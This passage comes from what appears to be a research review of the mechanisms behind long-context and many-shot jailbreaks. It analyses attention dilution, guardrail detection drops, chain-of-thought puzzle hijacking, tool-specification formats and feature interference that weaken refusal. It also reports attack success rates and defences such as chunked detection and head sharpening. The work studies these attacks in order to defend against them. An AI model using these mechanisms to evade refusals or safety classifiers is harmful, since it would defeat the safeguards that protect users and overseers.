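Some dilution is unavoidable if the context is long enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, considered a head whose highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$. With $n$ tokens in the context, every weight then satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

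No token can therefore keep a fixed share of attention as $n$ grows. They also proved that the scores are limited in this way for every head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. To illustrate this, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread more evenly as the sets grew.

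The context may have to be extremely long before this limit matters. On about 4,000 tokens of computer code, Veličković and colleagues found that the spread of scores in Google's Gemma 2B model ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. If a head kept the average spread in longer contexts, a 30-token request could hold at most 9% of its attention in a 100,000-token context. With the largest spread, the limit would allow the request to hold all the attention until the context reached nearly 80 million tokens. The theorem therefore does not show whether attention is diluted in the heads that support refusal at the lengths of real attacks.

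A head's share of attention also misses one route by which early text can matter. Tokens in the middle of a context can read a prompt and pass on what they read to later tokens. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls this relay and proves that it does not prevent forgetting. Take two different prompts of up to $P$ tokens, each followed by the same $t$ tokens of text, in a model with $L$ layers. Under mild conditions, the difference between the two residual streams is at most a constant times

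$$\frac{P\,(L + \log t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

Relay slows the decay only by logarithmic factors, but the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative at practical lengths. Xiang therefore measured the decay in small Pythia and Qwen models, with up to about 2,000 tokens of text after the prompt. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, increasing the text tenfold leaves about a quarter of the difference, whereas dilution under uniform attention would leave a tenth.

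One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with context length, such as $c \log n$. An advantage of $g$ then becomes $c g \log n$, and since $e^{c g \log n} = n^{cg}$, the request's share of attention doesn't shrink as filler is added, as long as $cg$ is at least 1. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes an early test on translation, in which scaling by $\log n$ helped models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens to translate longer ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) reports that models trained with such scaling from the start handle unfamiliar lengths better, and that adding it to existing models helps somewhat.

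How fast the factor should grow is less clear. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that $\log n$ is the critical rate in a simplified model. With less scaling, the representations of all tokens collapse towards a single direction, and with more, tokens stop exchanging information. Their result helps justify the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which too little scaling makes attention average over ever more tokens and too much makes it pick out a single one. Other analyses arrived at rates from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how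 many tokens score close to the maximum. Dilution thus depends on the number of these high-scoring tokens as well as on the total length.

Another option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies $\alpha$-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. The $k$ highest-scoring tokens keep all the attention, however long the context, if their advantage is at least

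$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a 30-token request would need an advantage of only about 0.37.

These results concern attention in general, and most of the experiments test ordinary abilities. For example, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) cites dilution as the cause when models fail to find relevant documents among a million tokens of text. Whether dilution also affects safety decisions has to be tested separately.

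### Dilution in safety classifiers

*LongGuard*, the guardrail study by Chen and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. It tested 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient mode, for a total of 15 configurations. The table gives the average detection rates used to calculate the drops of 51 and 18 points.

| Text added to reach the full length | 250 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
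| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Individual guardrails differed widely from these averages. With harmless filler, detection fell from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard, but only from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Part of WildGuard's decline came from formatting failures, since about 40% of its outputs at the full length had no valid format and counted as errors. On average, the guardrails still recognised safe text about as well as before.

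The type of filler had a small effect. Detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the Wikipedia text was related to the harmful passage's topic than when it was random. Shah and colleagues had suggested that related text makes chat models less safe because it draws more attention away from the request, but the guardrail result goes in the opposite direction.

To find the cause of the decline, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the input, where each of six guardrails produces its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. As harmless filler lengthened the texts from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, far less than the factor of 128 expected if attention were spread evenly. When copies of the passage supplied the extra length instead, the share of attention on harmful text rose.

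They also measured the *logit margin*, the difference between the model's raw output scores for the two verdicts:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A guardrail flags the text if the margin is positive. Harmless filler lowered the typical margin in all six guardrails, and in several of them the margin fell below zero for many harmful inputs. Repeating the harmful passage did not consistently lower the margin.

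Attention, margin and detection were also positively correlated across the 48 combinations of six guardrails and eight lengths. After controlling for the logarithm of length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection. The correlation between margin and detection is unsurprising, because the sign of the margin largely determines the verdict. The other two could partly reflect differences between guardrails, which the analysis did not control for. A guardrail that attends more to harmful text may be better at detecting it for other reasons.

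Experiments that hide part of the text give stronger evidence. On texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails detected 47.8% of harmful passages. Hiding the filler, which left only the harmful passage and the template visible, raised this to 70.2%. Showing an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage lowered it to 24.0%. The guardrails therefore did better because they saw the harmful text without the filler, not just because they had less to read.

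A second intervention left the filler visible but increased attention to the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler. Within these heads, they multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by a factor $f$ and rescaled the weights to sum to one, which turns a share $A$ into

$$\frac{fA}{1 + (f-1)A}$$

With $f = 8$, for example, a share of 5% becomes 30%. Detection rose by 1.5 points with $f = 2$, 3.8 with $f = 4$ and 6.4 with $f = 8$. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

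So attention in these heads influences the verdict, but even the largest boost recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did. The loss of attention from the last token in these heads is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of failure by itself. Dilution elsewhere could still contribute, because the selected heads accounted for roughly 28–52% of the attention on the passage, and the intervention did not change how earlier tokens had attended to it. Hiding the filler could also help in ways unrelated to attention shares, for example by removing features that interfere with the harmfulness signal.

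Chen and colleagues propose two remedies that require no retraining. *Chunked detection* splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. *Attention-head sharpening* divides the scores in the selected heads by a number below 1, which widens the differences between them. Dividing by 0.5, for instance, doubles a score advantage of 4 to 8, which would raise the attention on the 30-token request among 10,000 filler tokens from 14% to 90%. With settings tuned to the length and type of text, chunking raised the average score on five benchmarks by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. Both caused more false alarms. On the main benchmark, the guardrails flagged 17% of safe texts without either remedy, 29% with chunking and 22% with sharpening.

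### What dilution can affect in a many-shot prompt

As a many-shot prompt grows, the final request makes up a smaller share of it, but the total share of harmful text does not shrink. Suppose each shot has a 30-token harmful request and a 220-token answer, the final request also has 30 tokens, and every request token has an attention score 4 higher than every answer token. If we ignore the system prompt and the template, attention divides as follows.

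| Shots | Share on the final request | Share on all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 94% |
| 8 | 10% | 89% |
| 128 | 0.7% | 88% |

The final request loses attention much faster than it would among neutral filler, because the earlier requests get similar attention scores. But if a head supports refusal whenever it attends to a harmful request, nearly all of its attention still goes to harmful requests. This makes $u_{\text{rest}}$ almost as large as $u_{\text{req}}$ in the formula for what a head writes, so the head's contribution to refusal barely changes. Dilution can therefore explain the attack only if refusal depends on attention to something more specific than harmful requests in general, such as the final request or a safety instruction in the system prompt.

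Chen and colleagues also tested their guardrails on many-shot jailbreaks, and average detection fell from 93% in the shortest prompts to 39% in the longest, which contained up to 58,000 words. The drop cannot be due to harmful text becoming rarer. Two of the six guardrails detected virtually every prompt at all lengths, so the other four must have averaged less than 10% on the longest ones. For one of those four, 88% of the outputs had no valid format, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples in the prompt. That guardrail, at least, seems to have picked up a pattern from the examples instead of overlooking the harm. Chunking raised detection to 100% for all six guardrails, but it both shortens the input and breaks up the series of examples, so its success does not show whether the length or the examples caused the failures.

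For chat models, there is some evidence that the final request does lose attention. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tested four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters on three kinds of jailbreak, including a many-shot attack. They compared the attention that the harmful request received with and without the rest of the attack:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{share on the request within the attack}}{\text{share on the request alone}}$$

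Hu and colleagues used only eight examples in their many-shot prompts because longer prompts exceeded the available memory. Instead of adding examples, they varied the share of tokens in the examples that they replaced with the letter "x", from none to all. When they left more of the real text in place, the attention rate fell and the attack succeeded more often.

Since the placeholders kept the prompts at roughly the same length, the extra loss of attention must come from the content of the examples, so it is hard to count as evidence for an effect of length. In-context learning would produce the same loss, because a model can learn from examples only if some heads attend to them, and that leaves less attention for the request. The fall in attention could therefore be a by-product of learning rather than the reason refusal fails.

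Hu and colleagues also tested an intervention that sharpens attention within the prompt in every head. On a set of attacks that had all succeeded, sharpening reduced the average success rate to 51%, with little harm to ordinary answers. However, the set mixed many-shot prompts with three other kinds of attack, and Hu and colleagues did not report results for each kind. They also acknowledge that sharpening may focus attention on the rest of the attack instead of the request, and the model may then fail to answer because it misses what the user wants. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports a similar loss of attention to the request during long harmless reasoning, which contains no examples of compliance.

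If dilution is the cause, the heads supporting refusal should all weaken somewhat, unless they have a large advantage in their scores. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports a more selective pattern in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Successful attacks suppressed certain heads in early layers, while other heads in the middle layers continued to write strongly in the refusal direction. Some of those responded more strongly to the attack than to the plain request. Suppressing just eight of the early heads made the models answer over 95% of requests they had refused.

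When Yin and colleagues traced the suppression to individual tokens, they found that the text of the attack contributed negatively to the early heads. This corresponds to a negative $u_{\text{rest}}$, so the added text pushed against refusal as well as taking attention away from the request. Their data combined many-shot jailbreaks with several other attacks, so the pattern may not hold for many-shot prompts alone.

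The system prompt could also lose influence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked how much attention Llama 2 7B gave to its system prompt over a conversation. The share stayed almost constant within each turn and dropped from one turn to the next, whereas uniform dilution would have lowered it steadily with every token. The model followed its instructions less closely as the share dropped, but this does not show that one caused the other. If turn boundaries matter more than length, a many-shot prompt with hundreds of turns might weaken a system prompt more than prose of the same length.

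Examples can also strengthen a safety instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added a few examples to two kinds of system prompt. When the prompt told the model to produce safe responses, the examples reduced safety by 6.6% on average and by 21.2% at worst. When the prompt described the model as a safe assistant, they increased safety by 2.0% on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the decrease to attention dilution and the increase to examples reinforcing the assistant's role. But their dilution formula depends only on the lengths of the instruction and the examples, so it should apply equally to both prompts. The difference must come from what the instructions and examples mean together.

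The most direct test so far is Li (2026), *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, which added layers to Llama-3.1-8B that attend only to the system prompt. Their attention weights sum to one over the system prompt, so user text cannot dilute them. A many-shot attack succeeded against this model 25% of the time, compared with 38% for a control model with the same number of added parameters but no dedicated attention to the system prompt. This is evidence that access to the system prompt helps. However, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time against the unmodified model, so the additional training raised the success rate more than the dedicated attention lowered it.

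Li also put instructions in the system prompt and padded the user's message with essays, up to a total of 32,000 tokens. The model with the direct route followed 33.9% of the instructions, the control 31.8% and the unmodified model 41.4%. If dilution were the main reason models stop following their system prompt, the direct route should have helped much more. But the new layers were trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which may have limited their benefit. Xiang found that increasing attention to an instruction as a conversation grew made models follow it more closely, but a constant increase of the same average size worked just as well. Extra attention can therefore improve instruction-following even if falling attention did not cause it to weaken.

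Even complete dilution of the system prompt would explain only part of the attack, because chat models refuse most harmful requests without being instructed to. Dilution of the final request matters more, but none of these studies increased attention to that request alone in a many-shot prompt. An experiment could do so with the amplification from *LongGuard*, and boost one of the earlier harmful requests equally as a control. If dilution of the final request causes the jailbreak, boosting that request should restore refusal and the control should not. If the examples have taught the model to comply, neither boost should help much unless it also takes substantial attention away from the examples. A third comparison could test whether that loss of attention is enough to restore refusal, by moving attention from the examples to neutral text instead of the request.

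## How the refusal signal weakens during long harmless text

Attention shares are only an indirect guide to refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* takes the more direct approach of measuring the refusal component in reasoning models as the context fills with harmless text. In the attack it describes, a model works through a long, harmless puzzle before answering a harmful request. The attack succeeded 94–100% of the time against four commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

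The researchers argue that puzzle reasoning draws attention away from the request, which lowers the refusal component until it is too weak to trigger a refusal. They call this *refusal dilution*. The term is useful for the fall in the component itself, whether or not lost attention causes it.

### Longer reasoning and compliance

The idea came from a pilot that tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. The pilot involved no puzzle, so longer reasoning presumably meant more work on the harmful request as well as more text before the answer. The prompt also changed in the last condition, and encouraging a model to be thorough may itself make it more compliant.

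In a later test on GPT-5-mini, the attack's success did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. On 50 requests, the puzzle attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These rates differ by at most four requests, which could easily be chance. If the attack depended on long hidden reasoning, minimal effort should have protected the model. The researchers point out that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning. A model set to minimal effort might also work through the puzzle in its visible answer, so some harmless text would remain.

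Reasoning can also make models safer. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-mini and o1-preview resisted many-shot attacks better when they reasoned more, so what a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons.

### The fall in the refusal component

The researchers used Arditi and colleagues' method to extract a refusal direction from Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The direction has a large influence on refusal in this model. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

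Other reasoning models are harder to control this way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed refusal directions from four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. All four then complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30%. A single direction may therefore capture less of what produces refusal in these models.

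Let $c_L$ be the refusal component at the last token of the input, after a chain of thought of $L$ tokens. To see how $c_L$ changes with $L$, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by a harmless request, a harmful one, or a harmful one wrapped in a simple persona jailbreak. They let the model write 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning, then cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens.

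The refusal component was near zero in early layers and substantial after about layer 15. For both kinds of harmful request, it fell as the reasoning grew longer, most strongly in the late layers. It hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the longest context that fitted in memory. This is good evidence that the refusal component can fall without any examples of harmful compliance in the context.

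A harmless request has little refusal signal to lose. This could explain its stable result, which the researchers treat as a sign that the effect is specific to safety. Suppose a harmful request alone would give a component of 10, while a harmless request and the puzzle text would each give 2. If the request's share of the influence falls from 80% to 20%, the component drops from 8.4 to 3.6 for the harmful request and stays at 2 for the harmless one. Other features of the request, such as its topic or language, could fade in the same way. Measuring one of them would show whether the fading is limited to the safety signal.

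Another problem is that the researchers measured the refusal component at the last token of the puzzle reasoning. In the original run, the model went on to analyse the request before answering, but they left that part out. The component might recover once the model turns to the request. They also compared successful and failed attacks, but took those readings after the model had finished its answer, when a lower component could be a result of complying.

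### What the attention measurements show

To test whether lost attention explains the fall, the researchers calculated an *attention ratio* for each head:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} a_t}{\sum_{t \in P} a_t}$$

Here $H$ is the set of tokens in the harmful request, $P$ is the set of tokens in the puzzle prompt, and $a_t$ is the attention from the last token to token $t$. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 to 0.158. The drop was largest in layers 15 to 35.

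This measure cannot detect simple dilution within a head. The reasoning text is in neither sum, so if it only takes a share of the head's fixed total, both sums shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. A lower ratio within a head means that its scores have shifted from the request towards the puzzle prompt. That makes sense for a model that has been working on the puzzle, but the shift depends on what the text is about and may not occur with other text of the same length. The attention measurements also stop at 4,000 tokens, while the refusal component is measured up to 47,000.

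The researchers also mapped attention in ten attack samples at the point where the model began its harmful answer. Most of the attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. The maps measure shares of total attention, but they do not compare short reasoning with long reasoning, so they cannot show that length caused the imbalance.

### From switching heads off to restoring them

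To test for a causal effect, the researchers switched off the attention heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. (The paper's text gives the number of heads as 60, but its figure captions give 6.) Switching these heads off lowered the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

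The experiment shows that the selected heads support refusal, but not that refusal falls in long contexts because these heads attend less to the request. Removing the heads could lower refusal even if something else causes the drop in long contexts. Random heads are also a weak control, since many of them may have nothing to do with the request. A better control would be heads that attend to the request just as strongly but whose attention ratio stays constant as the reasoning grows.

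A direct test would restore what the long context supposedly took away. At 47,000 tokens, one could reset the selected heads' attention to the request to its level at 1,000 tokens, then measure

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{restored}} - c_{47{,}000}}{c_{1{,}000} - c_{47{,}000}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that lost attention in these heads explains the fall in the refusal component, and a value near 0 would mean it does not. A separate experiment could reset the component to its short-context value and check whether the model refuses. If this made the model refuse but restoring attention did not, refusal dilution would be a cause of the jailbreak, but something other than lost attention in these heads would be causing the dilution.

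No experiment has yet done both at full length in a chat or reasoning model. The closest test of the attention step is Chen and colleagues' guardrail study, where boosting attention to a harmful passage raised detection by at most 6.4 percentage points.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tests the other step, but it lowered the refusal component by questioning a proposition instead of stating it directly. The component fell in 99 of 105 samples, and affirming the proposition afterwards recovered only 63% of the drop. In a smaller set of 13 selected cases, shifting the model's internal state back along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11, while a random shift of the same size did so in only one. Restoring the component can therefore restore refusal, at least in selected cases.

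### Tool specifications and the refusal component

Agents, models that act through external tools, provide another test of how refusals change with long harmless text, because their prompts describe those tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in a chat prompt but only 3% of the same requests in an agent prompt.

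They then measured how well the refusal component separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They used 400 pairs of requests, held out 30% for testing, and extracted the refusal direction from chat prompts. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher refusal component than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 would mean no separation.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
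|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, with tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, with the specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, with meaningless words in the original format | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Padding accounts for about 6% of the drop in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 16% in Mistral. With 120 test pairs, differences of around 0.02 could be noise, so only the Qwen result gives much evidence that length matters. Most of the drop comes from the structured format developers usually use to list tools. Rewriting the same information as plain text largely restored the separation, whereas replacing the words with nonsense but keeping the format did not.

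Pan and colleagues also calculated the average change in Llama's residual stream when they switched the specifications from plain text to the structured format. For harmful requests, this change pointed partly away from refusal at every layer. Subtracting it during generation raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength of the subtraction made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. This is a restoration experiment, but the subtracted vector contains everything that the format changes, including effects unrelated to refusal.

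One possible reason is that training repeatedly pairs structured specifications with taking action, so the format makes the model more likely to act. A long puzzle could similarly put a model in a problem-solving mode. If so, the refusal component would fall because of what the text leads the model to do next, and a puzzle would lower it more than unrelated prose of the same length.

The padded prompts were only as long as the agent prompts, so length could still have a larger effect across tens of thousands of tokens. But experiments with longer padding do not show a consistent effect on behaviour either. Hadeliya and colleagues found that some models refused more as padding grew, and in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, random text weakened refusal far less than related text did.

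### What a reading at the last token misses

Researchers usually measure the refusal component at one token near the end of the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the token positions where activations most strongly cause refusal. They used 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in one key term, which was harmful in one prompt and harmless in the other, and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model while it processed the harmless one. The effect on refusal peaked in the middle layers just after the harmful term, weakened over the following tokens, and partly returned at the last token.

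The method may favour earlier positions somewhat, because a change there can affect every later token. The model may still have produced a strong refusal signal earlier in the text when the reading at the last token is low. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text after a request cannot alter the activations the model formed while reading it.

Hu and colleagues used this to build a jailbreak detector that examines several layers at every position and responds to the strongest signal. They trained it on ordinary prompts, without jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught all the prompts from one automated attack, but it caught none when they averaged over positions instead of taking the strongest signal. Averaging can thus dilute a measurement even when the signal itself is intact. However, they excluded prompts of more than 400 tokens from the training data and did not test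 many-shot attacks, so the detector may work less well in long contexts.

Position matters even more in reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then collapsed at the last few tokens, where a fixed template ends the chain of thought. In some better-aligned models, including Qwen3's thinking models, it collapsed little or not at all.

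A small set of attention heads seems to cause this late collapse by suppressing the refusal signal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, so the models still had the information they needed to refuse. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the collapse and led to more refusals. Longer reasoning can therefore make refusal less likely through suppression at the end, without the signal fading gradually beforehand. These models were reasoning about the harmful request, not a puzzle. The puzzle measurements stop before the closing template, so they would miss any late collapse or recovery.

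A model's written reasoning also influences whether it refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and pushed the model's activations away from refusal.

| Activations pushed away from refusal | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
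| Yes | Rewritten by the model during the intervention | 94% |
| No | The rewritten version | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse even when its activations had shifted towards compliance, and the rewritten reasoning made it comply about half the time without any change to its activations. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that a puzzle could also defeat refusal by replacing reasoning about the harm with reasoning about the puzzle. A short puzzle could do this too, which would fit the flat results for GPT-5-mini.

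Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that refusal depends on the particular chain of thought a model writes. For requests where the chain of thought mattered most, the opening sentence often determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, whereas GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually. The decision therefore can't be read at the same token in every reasoning model.

### Why harmful examples may behave differently

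In the puzzle experiments, the long text comes after the harmful request, so the distance between the request and the answer grows with the length of the text. In a many-shot jailbreak, the long text comes before the final request, and the answer follows that request directly. The earlier examples can therefore change how the model represents the request when it first reads it, which the puzzle reasoning cannot do because it comes later.

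Puzzles and many-shot examples may also affect the refusal component differently. A puzzle presumably adds little to it, so the component falls as the puzzle gains influence. Each many-shot example contains another harmful request, which could keep the component high. But the compliant answers could lower it if they gradually shift the model's internal state away from refusal, as fine-tuning might. Overall, the component could fall less than it does with a puzzle, or fall more for a different reason.

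In the filler test, researchers could put either harmless prose or harmful examples of equal length before the same request. They could then measure the refusal component at the template tokens just after the request and at the point within the request where the signal is strongest. If the examples lower the component much more than the prose does, most of that drop must come from their content rather than their length.

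## Interference between features as a possible cause

The refusal component can change even if the model attends to the request as much as before, because other active features overlap slightly with the refusal direction. In a long and varied context, these overlaps might add up until the model treats a harmful request as harmless. Most of the evidence for such interference comes from tiny networks and image classifiers, so the argument that it contributes to many-shot jailbreaks rests largely on arithmetic.

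### Interference in small networks and image classifiers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that compress many features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Without superposition, the network reconstructs the first feature with weights like (1, 0, 0, 0), so only that feature affects the result. With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε), so an attacker can change the output by slightly changing unrelated features. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far this explains attacks on real networks.

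Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed the link in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They also found the reverse effect: training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. They could test only this reverse effect in ResNet18, an image classifier, and only with an indirect measure of superposition. A strong attack there raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128.

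Vision transformers show the geometry more directly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) put a narrow layer before the output of these models. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also changed the scores for horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other causes exist.

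*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that the closer two concepts' directions are in a language model, the more often the model fails at tasks that combine them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that editing one feature can change the influence of others whose directions are strongly aligned with its own.

The attacks on image classifiers searched for the worst possible combination of features. The examples in a many-shot jailbreak are ordinary sentences that nobody has tuned to overlap with the refusal direction, so they should interfere with it much less.

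### How much noise random features add

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016. If $m$ features of strength one are active, with random signs, their overlaps partly cancel. The noise they add to the refusal reading has a standard deviation of

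$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

Suppose a harmful request gives a reading of 1, a harmless request gives 0, and the model refuses when the reading is above 0.5. The last column shows how often the noise would make the model answer a harmful request. It would make the model refuse a harmless request equally often.

| Active features | Noise | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |
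| 4,096 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 37% |

Random interference is unlikely to weaken the refusal reading much unless roughly a thousand features are active, each as strong as refusal. An optimised attack needs far fewer because it can activate features that all overlap negatively with refusal. If every overlap were −1/64, 64 features of that strength would cancel the reading completely.

Interference depends on how many features are active at once, which is far fewer than a model can represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store and read grows exponentially with its dimensions, provided few are active for any given text. Networks can also learn to ignore small spurious readings, but Gorton and Lewis point out that this works only while the total interference stays small.

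### Why a longer context need not add noise

A prompt of 100,000 tokens may well contain thousands of features, but they disturb the reading only if they reach the token where the model decides whether to refuse. Attention carries them there, and it takes an average. Suppose a head attends equally to $n$ tokens, each supplying a vector of length one in an unrelated direction. Every token contributes $1/n$ of a random overlap, so the noise is

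$$\sqrt{n}\times\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{1}{64} = \frac{1}{64\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.0016 for 100 tokens and 0.00016 for 10,000. By this calculation, a longer context makes the reading less noisy.

The signal from the request shrinks too, as its share of attention falls. With a share $A$, the ratio of noise to signal is

$$\frac{1-A}{64\,A\sqrt{n}}$$

In the earlier example of attention dilution, a 30-token request kept 1.6% of a head's attention among 100,000 filler tokens. Its signal would then be about a sixtieth of its original size but still some 300 times larger than the noise. Dilution would therefore stop the model from refusing long before random interference mattered. The noise would match the signal only if the head gave the whole request no more attention than a single filler token, and even then only after about 4,000 tokens.

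However, some evidence suggests that later tokens carry more features. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. It rose steadily with position in the text, which they interpret as the activations holding more concepts. But they measured how activations at the same position differ between texts. Those differences could grow at later positions because the preceding text could have covered more things, even if each token carries no more features.

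### Normalisation and correlated features

Normalisation is the first of two complications that could make interference more harmful than this arithmetic suggests. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before passing it to each layer. One refusal feature and $m$ others, all of strength one, give a vector of length about $\sqrt{m+1}$. After rescaling to length one, the refusal signal is $1/\sqrt{m+1}$, while the noise stays close to 1/64. Going from 100 features to 1,000 would therefore cut the signal from 0.10 to 0.03. A layer that compares the rescaled signal with a fixed threshold could then miss a harmful request because the vector contains so many other features.

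The second complication is that features in real text are not independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. If the overlaps of different tokens with the refusal direction have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging reduces the noise only to

$$\frac{1}{64}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \rho\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}/64$ instead of zero. That is still small. A consistent bias is more dangerous, because averaging does not reduce it at all. If a thousand features at one token overlap with the refusal direction by −0.001 on average, they cancel a reading of 1.

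Training probably limits such biases in ordinary text. Stevinson and colleagues found that in their toy networks, features that often occur together tend to be arranged in ways that reduce interference. Conversations in which an assistant keeps complying with harmful requests are rare in training data, so training would do less to reduce interference between their features. But a bias that comes from the demonstrated compliance is hard to distinguish from in-context learning.

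Features may also have less room than the size of the residual stream suggests. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that most of the residual stream has an effective dimensionality of 33 to 65, although it has thousands of dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the cosine between two random features would typically be 0.14, and 12 such features would produce as much noise as 1,000 would in the full space. This probably overstates the interference, since measures of effective dimensionality give most weight to the directions that vary most, and weaker features can still use the rest.

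### Noise in both directions or a shift in one

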